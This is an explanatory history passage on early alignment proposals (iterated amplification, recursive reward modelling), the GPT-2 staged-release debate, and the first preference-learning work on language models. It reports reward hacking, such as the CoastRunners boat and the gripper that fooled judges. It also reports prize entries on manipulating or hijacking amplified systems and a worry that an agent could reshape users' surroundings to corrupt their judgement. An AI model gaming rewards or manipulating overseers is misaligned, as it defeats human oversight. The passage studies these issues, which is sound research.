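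In these experiments, H was a hand-written program, not a person, and it always split the problem sensibly. The results show that a model can learn steadily from a team of its own copies, which was not obvious beforehand, since early copies answer at random. They leave open whether people can split hard real questions into useful parts. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their experiments "don't shed any light" on this. In its announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI described the tests as "simple toy algorithmic domains" and the idea as being in its very early stages, and promised experiments with people later.

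### DeepMind's two assumptions

A month later, Leike and colleagues published an agenda that extends the 2017 method, in which a model of people's judgements provides the agent's reward. Their first assumption was that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They argued that most people can work out what others want, and that machine learning already handles concepts nobody can define precisely, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog.

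Leike and colleagues also assumed that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. If so, people can train agents to do things that people can't do themselves, as with the 2017 backflip. They wanted to leave room for solutions like Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended, without also rewarding tricks like the CoastRunners boat's. They admitted that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer is as hard as giving it, but thought it would hold if the user also asked for an explanation.

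The agenda includes a short proof that a suitable reward function exists whenever acceptable behaviour is possible. The proof uses a function that rewards the agent every few steps, but only if everything it has done so far is acceptable. The proof is correct but of little practical help, because anyone who could write that function would already know how to recognise acceptable behaviour in every case. Leike and colleagues warned that their research might not succeed and that nobody should read it as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

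The recursive step is for results that are too hard for the user to judge unaided. Rohin Shah explained it in the Alignment Newsletter with the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading and rating every attempt would take far too long, so the user first trains simpler agents to summarise plots and assess prose and characters, then uses their reports to rate the novels.

In the LessWrong discussion that followed Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), Leike gave another example, in which one agent proposes a plan and a second names its greatest weakness. The user decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, then scores the plan. Much as in debate, the first agent wins if its plan withstands the second agent's objection.

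He was answering a commenter who had pictured agents adding 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 by working out 1 + 2 and 3 + 4 separately. That describes amplification, which splits the task itself. In recursive reward modelling, the first agent does the whole task and the helpers split up only the judging.

Shah had doubts about the proposal, which seemed to him less recursive than amplification or debate because the helpers' jobs are usually different in kind from the main task. It also needs quick results, but an agent that teaches mathematics to children might take months to produce anything a person could judge. Leike's version with plans reduces the delay by letting the user score a plan before anyone carries it out, but that score is only a prediction.

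### What turned up outside the specialist sites

According to Plushcap's tally of Hacker News submissions, OpenAI's amplification post got 41 points, ranking 28th among 42 submissions of the company's posts in 2018. The post on OpenAI Five, a team of programs that played Dota 2, got 646. The debate announcement got only 4, despite its online game and press coverage.

Such scores depend heavily on luck. Two submissions of the same OpenAI post about growth in computing power went up on the same day, and one got 347 points while the other got 3. The tally doesn't include comments, so it can't show what anyone thought of amplification. It also doesn't cover DeepMind.

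Searches by title found no Hacker News comments on either proposal and no Reddit thread about amplification. Searches also found no press articles about either one, but did not cover newspaper archives or Reddit threads about DeepMind's agenda. Reporters or developers may have discussed both proposals in places the searches missed.

### Ten thousand dollars for a fatal flaw

Specialists had been discussing amplification for months before the October paper, because Christiano had already described it in blog posts. In spring 2018 he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, in the LessWrong post *Prize for probable problems*. He already knew of plenty of possible problems and wanted arguments that the natural fixes would fail.

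Wei Dai won $5,000 for a discussion of corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it. Christiano hoped that a model could learn corrigibility from people who see only a little information at a time, because they are harder to manipulate. Dai argued that small pieces of information leave out much of what the model needs to learn, and that large pieces bring back the danger of manipulation.

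A user called eric_langlois won $3,000 for a related argument. Even if each copy sees too little for anyone to manipulate it, the copies together can probably carry out any computation, so the right input could make the whole system run an attacker's program. The entrant compared this to return-oriented programming, a hacking technique in which the attacker controls the order in which pieces of a program run without changing its code. William Saunders added that restricting what each copy sees may make such an attack harder to notice. The remaining $2,000 went to a user called William_S for clearly explaining a constraint on the design that would make people less optimistic about it.

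Some entries that won nothing raised equally basic problems. One commenter asked how H could split a problem that people solve through sudden insight, since they can't observe the mental search that produces the idea. Christiano pointed to AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. It can't explore every line of play, so it explores a few, trains a network to imitate the result, and uses the network to search deeper next time. The commenter was not convinced, because a shortcut learned by a network may not help with a longer problem. Another user suggested asking the model which branch was most likely to contain a solution and trying that one first, which would help on average but not in the worst case.

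Another entry concerned the new kinds of question that the system takes on as it improves, which nobody can train it on in advance. In the entry's account, each version handed the questions it couldn't answer to an earlier one, so a single overconfident version anywhere in the chain could cause an accident. Christiano said this misdescribed the method, which splits a hard question into easier ones instead of handing it to a weaker model. But he agreed that the system would need guarantees about questions that nobody could yet sample, and wrote, "This might well be the diciest part of the scheme."

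A third critic compared amplification to a company in which Alice can reach Bob in another department only through the chief executive, and expected messages to get garbled on the way. One reply suggested asking several copies the same question and checking whether they agreed. Christiano and colleagues later found the comparison with organisations encouraging, noting that teams of people often outperform individuals and that copies of a model have no office politics or conflicting aims. The teamwork also doesn't have to be efficient, since one copy can still learn from a team that does 10 percent better than it does alone.

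Christiano set an unusually specific target. He wanted the extra resources needed to make a system aligned, as a share of the total, to fall towards zero as systems grew. He would be pessimistic even if alignment always doubled the resources needed, and proof of this would qualify for the prize. By that standard, the doubled computing in the October experiments would be bad news if the same ratio held for large systems.

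In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, drafted in March 2018, Yudkowsky made the broader criticism that each of Christiano's answers settled one objection but seemed to make others worse. He could not find one concrete version of the scheme in which all the parts worked at once. The October paper did give a concrete version, but only for puzzles that a short program could split into smaller ones.

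Christiano chose the winners himself and did not promise to be fair. He said the entries had clarified his thinking and shown him where he needed to explain himself better, but they did not lead him to give up the approach.

### Was DeepMind's agenda new?

Dai first asked whether DeepMind's agenda was just a subset of Christiano's. In an earlier post, Christiano had suggested applying reward modelling recursively. Dai was glad that more people would work on those ideas, but disappointed that DeepMind was probably not developing a separate approach.

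Leike answered in the LessWrong thread that he was "not entirely sure" and that other people struggled to understand Christiano's agenda too. His team had taken amplification to mean training a model to imitate an expert's reasoning, which was quite different from their own idea. If amplification was as broad as he now believed, it also covered debate and AlphaGo, and he could not easily say what it left out. He passed the question on to Christiano.

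Christiano replied that iterated amplification was a general framework with two alternating steps. Amplification makes an agent more capable, usually by letting copies of it work on parts of a task, and distillation trains a faster agent to match the result. He said recursive reward modelling fits this description, but he understood that DeepMind had developed it mostly independently. Debate does not strictly fit, though he and Irving expected that debate and amplification would either both work or both fail. He had meant the framework as a tool for analysis, not a claim of ownership, and he hoped he had not made it harder for others to get credit.

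Another user pointed out that DeepMind itself had called the recursive step an instance of iterated amplification in its blog post. Dai had seen the acknowledgement but still wanted to know what the agenda added to Christiano's earlier post. Nobody in the thread named a technical difference, so the central idea was probably not new, even if DeepMind reached it separately. Leike and colleagues did add a list of expected difficulties, possible remedies and ways to check whether a trained agent can be trusted, which gave other researchers specific problems to work on.

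Dai's second objection was that people judge sensibly in familiar situations, but a powerful agent could change a user's surroundings until the user's judgement stopped being reliable. Leike agreed that this was important and said DeepMind was thinking about it, but the agenda omitted it and concentrated on aligning one agent with one user. Dai doubted that anyone could separate the two problems. If a user's wishes make sense only within a narrow range of situations, an agent that follows them outside that range is not really aligned. Dai asked DeepMind to say clearly what would remain unsolved, so that alignment did not look easier than it was.

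### Why debate may have reached more people

MIT Technology Review, Fast Company and The Next Web all covered the debate proposal. If amplification and DeepMind's agenda got less press attention, the most obvious reason is that they had no demonstration. OpenAI could not easily have turned the amplification experiments into something like the debate game, because a program played the human's part in them.

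The amplification post offered nothing to play or watch, but it outscored the debate post on Hacker News. Two scores are weak evidence of what programmers wanted, but they don't support the idea that a demonstration won them over.

Vocabulary probably mattered as well. Most readers know what a debate is, and Knight could begin with an AI system that fights with itself, whereas "iterated amplification" means nothing to a newcomer. But a reporter could have used OpenAI's plain example of amplification, in which a person defends a computer network by considering attacks on the servers, then attacks on the routers, and then how the two might interact.

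The idea was hard to define, even for researchers in the field. Leike had consulted Christiano while writing the agenda, yet he was unsure what amplification included. After several rounds of replies, one participant in the prize discussion was still "very confused" about which problems Christiano was trying to solve. Christiano had conceded when he announced the prize that he had not yet expressed his ideas clearly.

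OpenAI announced amplification on its own website, as it had announced debate, so publication on specialist blogs is a poor explanation for amplification's limited reach. That explanation fits recursive reward modelling better, because DeepMind announced that agenda on a Medium page for its safety researchers. The announcement also set out future research, with no new experiment for a reporter to describe.

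## How did engineers react when OpenAI withheld GPT-2?

Programmers outside the specialist forums had little to say about amplification or recursive reward modelling, but they argued at length about GPT-2. OpenAI announced this language model on 14 February 2019 and at first declined to release it in full. OpenAI withheld the model to prevent misuse, not to solve alignment, but some of the same people worked on both. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who had written the blog post about the boat race, co-wrote the announcement. Amanda Askell, who published a call for social scientists with Geoffrey Irving five days after the announcement, worked on OpenAI's May update about GPT-2. The decision affected engineers more directly than the training proposals had, because it denied them a kind of model that laboratories usually shared.

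### What OpenAI held back

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Given an opening, it continued in the same style. In its best-known sample, it turned two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes into a news story. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that a good sample usually took a few tries, and that about half the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit. The model also sometimes made errors, such as describing fires burning under water.

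OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but not the full model, the training data or the training code. It gave four examples of possible misuse: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing.

OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that the field would have time to discuss the consequences. It promised to return to the subject in six months but set no date for releasing what it had withheld.

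OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in its May update. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, described the February release as the first stage, but the February post had not mentioned any further stages. The early critics were therefore responding to the withholding of a model that OpenAI might never release.

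| Month in 2019 | Largest public model | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, and a legal agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

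OpenAI cited several findings in support of the final release. For one, Cornell researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger models. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, so OpenAI reasoned that releasing the largest one would add little risk. The evidence was fairly narrow. According to the methods appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the researchers recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and ran the survey on three dates because they were testing three models. The first round used a single *New York Times* story about North Korea. The 0.19-point gap between the two largest models could easily be partly due to differences in who took part on each date.

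OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used on its own. For example, if a site received 10,000 posts from people and 100 from GPT-2, a detector that was wrong 5 percent of the time in both directions would flag 500 of the human posts and 95 of GPT-2's. About five out of six flagged posts would therefore have been written by people. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9 percent or more.

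The company also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues had watched public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical skill, and attributed it to the press coverage. They could not rule out misuse by governments or organised criminals. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, another partner, had shown that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. The lack of visible misuse was reassuring about the smaller models but could not show what would have happened if OpenAI had released the largest one in February.

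### "Too dangerous"

In its February post, OpenAI wrote about "concerns" and "potential" misuse and said it was unsure, but it did not call GPT-2 dangerous. *Wired* called the model *The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public*, and the *Guardian* ran a column headlined *AI can write just like me. Brace for the robot apocalypse*. In November, The Verge's headline, *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous to share* (2019), attributed the judgement to OpenAI. The article was more careful, and explained that the company had held the model back for fear that people would use it to spread fake news, spam and disinformation.

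The Next Web, which had itself run a misleading headline about the debate game a year earlier, investigated how this had happened. OpenAI had emailed selected journalists under embargo. About half of the email was about GPT-2 and half was about the ethics of releasing such models in general, and reporters combined the two. OpenAI later explained that it could not be sure the model was safe but had not known it to be dangerous, and that it was more worried about text generators in general than about GPT-2.

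OpenAI annoyed researchers by giving journalists advance access to GPT-2. Matt Gardner, who worked on language processing, complained on Twitter that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up," he wrote. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had published a list of possible harms without detailed analysis, and that outside experts could not check the list without the model.

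OpenAI made the headlines likely by showing reporters an impressive model and telling them the public couldn't have it. In 2016, "Safely Interruptible Agents" had prompted unplanned "big red button" headlines with one vivid sentence in its abstract. With GPT-2, OpenAI chose which journalists saw the model early and when they could publish.

### The charge of clickbait

Anima Anandkumar, a prominent machine-learning researcher, accused OpenAI of using the supposed danger as clickbait. The Next Web paraphrased her as being more worried about fake news about AI than about fake news written by AI. Yann LeCun joked that every new human could also spread conspiracy theories, and asked whether people should stop having babies.

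The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton thought both sides of the dispute over GPT-2 might be partly right. He explained why in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, a February 2019 blog post that Zeus News carries in full. OpenAI's staff often spoke about AI falling into the wrong hands, so he found it plausible that the fake articles had genuinely alarmed them. But he also accused the company of habitually using its blog to win attention for immature work, especially on safety. His example was the *New York Times* coverage of the "unsurprising finding" that an agent with the wrong objective learns the wrong behaviour, evidently a reference to the boat race. Lipton therefore judged GPT-2 partly by how OpenAI had publicised its alignment research.

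Lipton's main technical point was that GPT-2 was good but ordinary work. Any of tens of equally strong laboratories might have produced it within a month or two, he wrote, so withholding it would achieve nothing. A reader named Kaj replied that OpenAI had already acknowledged this and only hoped to gain time. Lipton answered that addressing an objection was not the same as answering it convincingly, and that "a PR stunt is the wrong vehicle" for a serious discussion of misuse.

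Another reader, who had published on machine learning in the 1980s before moving to other fields, defended the press. He had not known that a program could write long, coherent passages, and he thought specialists had forgotten how remarkable this looked to everyone else. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, agreed, reporting in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that every layperson he had spoken to was amazed. He had warned for some time that people could misuse language models, but found that few took the warning seriously until OpenAI demonstrated GPT-2.

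### Would openness have been safer?

The magazine *The Gradient* published an essay on each side. Hugh Zhang, one of its editors, argued for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from the blast, but people who know about Photoshop doubt a picture of Vladimir Putin riding a bear. Zhang therefore thought the best defence against deceptive technology was to make as many people as possible familiar with it.

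Zhang also worried about the effect on research, because engineers build on one another's code and check surprising results by running it. People would trust OpenAI's results because of its reputation, but if secrecy became normal, they would have no way to catch a less honest laboratory. He accepted that a short delay might sometimes make sense, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date.

Another, weaker argument of his was that GPT-2's unselected samples were much worse than the selected ones OpenAI had published. One of GPT-2's creators pointed out that he had linked to the wrong file, and he conceded that the correct samples were much closer to the selected ones.

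The EFF criticized OpenAI's use of the phrase "responsible disclosure", which comes from computer security. There, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the manufacturer privately, waits for a fix and then publishes. No manufacturer can fix fake text, and OpenAI had not said when it would stop withholding the full model. The EFF asked OpenAI to at least give the model to academics.

OpenAI later did much of what these critics had asked for. It gave four universities and research institutes access to GPT-2 to study misuse, detection and bias, and in August it gave a rough timetable for releasing the full model. Its reports do not show whether the criticism prompted these steps.

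Howard tried to work out what the delay would achieve. OpenAI's previous model had needed eight graphics processors for a month, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so he estimated that training it would take a month on ten rented servers with eight processors each. At $7.34 an hour per server, that would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Other laboratories would need at least a couple of months to catch up, which gave everyone some time to prepare. But a government planning to disrupt an election could easily afford $100,000, while the small organisations that might study or counter its propaganda could not. Withholding the model would therefore leave fewer people able to defend against misuse, and Howard concluded that he did not know whether this was worse than the earlier misuse that releasing it would bring.

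### A rehearsal

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient. His main fear was astroturfing, the faking of public support. Investigators had spotted mass-produced comments on internet rules sent to a US regulator because nearly all followed the same template, but GPT-2 could write every comment differently. He admitted that the governments and corporations with the most to gain could build their own version, and he expected somebody to put a copy online within months anyway.

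He supported the decision because the stakes were low. Researchers needed practice in deciding what to publish before they built much more dangerous models, and GPT-2 was "a good toy example". This makes most of the technical criticism irrelevant, since withholding a model for practice isn't a mistake just because the model is harmless. But the practice helps only if people know that it is practice, and anyone who read that a model was too dangerous to release would have thought the danger was real.

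Some ordinary readers had understood the idea at once. On the evening of the announcement, latkes (2019) opened a thread titled *Better Language Models and Their Implications* on MetaFilter, a general-interest discussion site. Within 40 minutes, a user called vogon_poet suggested that the decision was "more of a meta-experiment about research norms" than a sign that OpenAI expected serious harm. The user was also disappointed that there was "no big new idea" behind GPT-2, only a lot of data and money.

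Another user in the thread saw no potential for abuse because people could already write everything GPT-2 could. Someone replied that millions of people could write such things but mostly didn't, while a program would let one person do the work of thousands. Commenters also predicted automated telephone scams and software that would read someone's stolen email and imitate their style.

### Hacker News through 2019

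The first Hacker News discussion, in February, contained nearly all the arguments that the essays developed. Users asked what was "open" about OpenAI. Some thought that withholding the model would leave it to governments and rich companies, the opposite of OpenAI's founding purpose. Others answered that governments were not the only danger, because plenty of people would cause trouble for fun if given the tool. Many simply shared their favourite samples.

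When OpenAI released the second-smallest model in May, much of the conversation was practical. Developers discussed how to fit it into the memory of a single graphics card. One had trained the smallest model on the site's headlines, and it generated "How to Make a T-Shirt in 10,000 hours". There was also anger, for opposite reasons. One user accused OpenAI of releasing something harmful in instalments to escape blame, while another found it odd that an organisation founded to share AI was hoarding it.

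The accusation that OpenAI was seeking publicity came up again in August, after two students at Brown University trained and published a model of GPT-2's full size. Training it had cost about $50,000, and one commenter argued that because any government could pay that, the secrecy had been "all just marketing". Others pointed out that $50,000 covered one training run and that finding the right settings had taken many more. Another user quoted OpenAI's February statement to show that the company had never claimed nobody could copy the model. One user had at first been amused by the decision to withhold GPT-2, but came to agree with it over the months after thinking about how much reporters rely on Twitter to judge public opinion.

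By November anyone could try the full model. It wrote a biography of a Korean climber in which K2, the world's second-highest mountain, was in China and seemed to be the third-highest in Europe. Users argued about whether a reader who knew nothing about climbing would notice the errors. One warned that such errors hardly mattered for propaganda, because a flood of comments of one to three sentences could make an unpopular opinion look popular. In February a critic on a smaller forum had found a similar flaw in GPT-2's unicorn story, in which the unicorns had four horns.

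These discussions support Howard's point that people understand a tool better once they can use it. In February, programmers had mostly argued about OpenAI's motives and a few selected samples. In November, they could test the model on subjects they knew, and they debated the more useful question of how good a fake has to be before it does damage.

### Was it a publicity stunt?

OpenAI certainly sought publicity, since it arranged the press coverage and wanted a public discussion. Zelikman defended the publicity in a passage headed "Legislation Needs Hype". A commenter in the developer forum thread *OpenAI’s massive new NLP model* was astonished to see a language model in the *Sydney Morning Herald* and could not tell whether "clever marketing" or the model's quality had put it there, though both probably had.

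The evidence suggests that OpenAI's stated concern was sincere, although critics usually implied that it was a pretence. Ten months before withholding GPT-2, OpenAI had written in its charter that it expected safety concerns to reduce its publishing. After withholding the model, it spent nine months researching misuse and detection, reported results that made its fears look less urgent, and released the model for free.

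OpenAI also argued for caution in private. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built a copy of GPT-2 in 2019 and announced that he would release it, but changed his mind after an hour's conversation with OpenAI researchers. In *Addendum*, he explained that his copy had turned out weaker than the original, but that he still did not want to encourage individuals to override other researchers' safety concerns, because the next case might be far more serious. The engineer Yaroslav Bulatov recalled in 2026 that he had planned to release a similar model in 2019 until friends at OpenAI "pushed us to keep weights closed", meaning the trained parameters that others would need to run the model themselves. These conversations suggest that OpenAI was not interested only in headlines, though it may also have wanted to protect its lead.

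Later events make the commercial motive harder to dismiss. In June 2020, OpenAI launched its first commercial product, which gave customers paid access to a larger language model whose weights it did not publish. Slashdot relayed Bloomberg's report of the launch as *Trillions of Words Analyzed, OpenAI Sets Loose AI Language Colossus*. By then, keeping a model private was both cautious and profitable, and outsiders could no longer tell which reason counted for more. That doesn't show that OpenAI had planned a product when it withheld GPT-2, which it never sold. The fairest verdict is that OpenAI's concern was sincere and that the announcement was a publicity campaign for it, poorly suited to engineers.

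### The argument again in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic, which Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and other former OpenAI staff had founded, restricted its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. Within hours, Hacker News users were discussing an old article about GPT-2 that surprisetalk (2026) had posted under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)*.

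Several commenters treated the two cases as one long advertising campaign. One asked for a compilation of "classic OpenAI moments" and listed other models the company had supposedly found frightening. But much of the discussion defended the 2019 decision. One user quoted OpenAI's warning that cheaper fake content would force people to become more sceptical of what they read, and added, "It ended up just like that." Another found it strange that people had laughed at OpenAI in 2019 and were still laughing now that machine-written junk was everywhere. In reply, someone suggested that people were instead angry that OpenAI had identified the problem correctly and released the model anyway.

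A second thread, *GPT-2* (AbuAssar, 2026), followed on 9 June, the day Anthropic released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. It linked to a retrospective on GPT-2. The user minimaxir, who had built software for GPT-2 in 2019, thought caution was more reasonable then, because nobody knew what good text generation would do to society. People knew more by 2026, and minimaxir considered Anthropic's talk of danger "a marketing gimmick". Another commenter said OpenAI had been "entirely correct" in hindsight, given the social damage from cheap machine-written text. A third thought the decision was premature but the attitude was right, since it is hard to tell in advance which model will be the dangerous one.

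A user in surprisetalk's thread noted that the comparison has limits. OpenAI had refused to publish a model's weights, while Anthropic was refusing most people any access. People feared that GPT-2 might fill websites with false or worthless text, whereas a model like Mythos can find and exploit flaws in software that people depend on. The "responsible disclosure" that the EFF had rejected for GPT-2 makes much more sense for Mythos, because organisations with early access can fix their programs before others attack them.

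### Caution or scepticism?

The sceptics were right about GPT-2 itself. Other groups copied it within months, as Lipton and Howard had expected, and OpenAI had spoken to more than five of them by August 2019. No serious harm came to light in the months when OpenAI was looking for it. The researcher Melanie Mitchell was also right to call the "too dangerous" headline "overwrought".

OpenAI was right that the technology would make fake text cheaper to produce, and by 2026 even people who disliked the company were complaining about this. LeCun's joke and the MetaFilter objection, that humans could already write the same things, have held up poorly because they ignored how much text a model could produce. As minimaxir pointed out, people in 2019 worried about spam and phishing, and nobody was thinking of students handing in machine-written homework.

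A correct forecast doesn't prove that the delay helped. Most of the generated text that later spread online came from much stronger models, which people used through companies' websites and apps without needing the weights, so withholding GPT-2's weights for nine months could not have prevented it. The delay did lead to research on detection, and other developers, including the Allen Institute for AI and Hugging Face, adopted similar policies for their own models.

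Staged release had a mixed record afterwards. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), some researchers still recommended it, but it depends on the model staying private between stages. Stability AI tried a version of it in 2022, offering its image generator Stable Diffusion online before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

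## What did readers notice when preference learning reached language models?

On 19 September 2019, OpenAI announced that it had trained its second-largest GPT-2 model on people's choices between pieces of text. The largest was still private. Ziegler and colleagues had applied to writing a method used in 2017 to teach backflips and Atari games. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues used a refined version to produce summaries that people preferred to human-written ones. The two papers contain much of the method behind later chatbots, but they drew little public comment at the time. A bug was among the few details that Hacker News users discussed.

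### Starting from a model that can already write

The one-legged robot of 2017 had to learn everything from scratch, but GPT-2 could already write fluent English, so people's choices only had to steer its writing.

For each prompt, such as an article to summarise, GPT-2 wrote four responses, and a labeller hired through the data company Scale AI picked the best one. Labellers spend much of their effort reading the prompt, so choosing among four responses makes better use of their time than choosing between two.

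The reward model was another copy of GPT-2, with a new final layer that produced a single number for each prompt and response. Ziegler and colleagues kept the 2017 formula linking rewards to choices and extended it to four options. GPT-2 then generated two million responses while a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to score higher. The score applied to the whole response, so the algorithm had to determine which words had contributed to it.

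### The penalty for drifting

A language model that learns only to please a reward model soon stops writing like a person. In one test, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human judges with a program that rated how positive a text was. With nothing to restrain it, the model continued a passage about a woman in love with phrases like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The researchers prevented this by subtracting a penalty from the score:

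R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

- x is the prompt and y is the response.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The researchers scaled it so that the original model's responses had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes y, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model would have written it.
- β sets the strength of the penalty. It was 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

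Suppose the reward model gives a clear summary a score of 2, and the model in training is 20 times as likely to write it as the original model was. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.3 and the summary's final reward is about 1.7.

Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives some gibberish a score of 5. The original model would produce this gibberish once in 10⁴⁰ samples, and the new model produces it half the time. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is about 91, so the penalty is 9.1 and the gibberish's total reward is −4.1.

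The best possible model under this rule gives each response a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), where ρ is the original model's probability and r is the score. Training therefore reweights the original model's possible responses. If two responses were equally likely before training and one scores 0.1 higher, that one becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 0.1. Text that the original model would almost never produce stays rare unless it scores much higher than the alternatives.

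The penalty also discourages the model from giving the same response every time, and it keeps the text close to the kind that people judged to train the reward model. In the style tasks, labellers judged only whether a continuation was happy or vividly descriptive, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. They had borrowed the idea for the penalty from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues.

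### Labellers who rewarded copying

For the style tasks, the model was first trained on 5,000 comparisons. Labellers then preferred its continuations to those of the original model 88 percent of the time for happy text and 86 percent for descriptive text. Training on another 15,000 comparisons made no clear difference.

Summaries needed 60,000 comparisons, and the model learned to produce them mostly by copying sentences. It did this with some skill. It began with the article's first three words in 78 percent of news summaries, but in only 1 percent when the article opened with an uninformative label such as "Winner:". The researchers checked 30 summaries of each type for accuracy:

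| Model | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, news | Sentences copied, Reddit | Accurate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with no further training | 8% | 6 of 30 | 4% | 6 of 30 |
| Trained to imitate human-written summaries | 16% | 19 of 30 | 3% | 8 of 30 |
| Trained on comparisons | 98% | 29 of 30 | 71% | 26 of 30 |
| Trained on both | 30% | 20 of 30 | 6% | 11 of 30 |

Copying had an advantage, since a sentence lifted from an article is usually still true. The models that paraphrased often introduced false claims by swapping names or joining sentences.

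Labellers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of the Reddit posts and 84 percent of the news articles, but accuracy doesn't explain why. The researchers thought the human-written summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. They had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and had not mentioned copying. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labellers wanted to work quickly and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". They even preferred the article's first three sentences to the trained model's summaries.

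The 2017 robot gripper had also exploited its human judges, but it fooled people who were trying to evaluate it, whereas some of these labellers may have barely evaluated the summaries.

The rates at which people agreed on the best response should have been a warning. On Reddit summaries, two researchers picked the same best response out of four 61 percent of the time. A researcher and a labeller agreed 38 percent of the time according to the paper's appendix, or 46 percent according to its main text. Random choices would have agreed 25 percent of the time. But Ziegler and colleagues calculated these rates afterwards. They collected labels while the model trained, with about 30 minutes between a new sample and its label, and often found a drop in quality only after a run had finished.

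### A sign error overnight

Ziegler and colleagues also described what happened when someone reorganised the code and introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, because the penalty for drifting would have become a bonus. But the bug reversed the sign of the penalty as well, so the penalty ended up working as intended while the judgement of quality was upside down. The model was in effect maximising

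−r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Training pushed the model toward the text that people would rate lowest, while keeping it in natural English. Labellers on the happy-text task had instructions to treat sexually explicit content as strongly negative, even in a cheerful continuation, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had ended. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any assembly-line worker stop production, so that any labeller could halt a run that was going wrong.

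The drift penalty made the accident worse in one respect, because it kept the output readable. The human judgements also made it worse, because a reward model that has learned what people want can also identify what they least want, and a single sign error is enough to train the language model to produce it.

### Better labels and better summaries

For the 2020 paper, Stiennon and colleagues concentrated on summaries and changed how they worked with labellers. They hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, which gave them less reason to hurry. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes a training process for new labellers, a shared chat room for questions and one-to-one video calls. The researchers also stopped collecting labels during training. Instead, they sent out comparisons in large batches, and checked the results and retrained the models between batches.

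Labellers now chose between two summaries and agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time. Researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time, so the labellers matched their judgments about as well as could be expected. These figures cannot be compared directly with those from 2019, because two people choosing at random between two summaries would agree half the time.

The models were larger relatives of GPT-2, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate the short "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") summaries that Reddit users write for their own posts. They were then trained on comparisons, with the penalty now measuring how far they drifted from the versions trained only to imitate.

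Labellers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the ones Reddit users wrote 61 percent of the time. The figure was 43 percent for a model about ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter model reached 70 percent, partly because it wrote longer summaries, and about 65 percent after a correction for length. It also wrote good summaries of news articles, although all its human feedback had concerned Reddit posts.

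*Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) compared its model's summaries with the line or two that Reddit users had dashed off at the end of their posts, so "better than human" would be too strong a description. Labellers gave the model's summaries a perfect overall score 45 percent of the time, against 23 percent for the users' own. In a published review, a NeurIPS reviewer called such reference summaries "usually noisy", and OpenAI itself said they were not of the highest possible quality.

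To get this improvement, Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of hours of labellers' time, whereas training a system to play an Atari game in 2017 had taken about five. Training the larger model with reinforcement learning also took about 320 days of combined processing time across many graphics processors.

### What happens when the score goes too high

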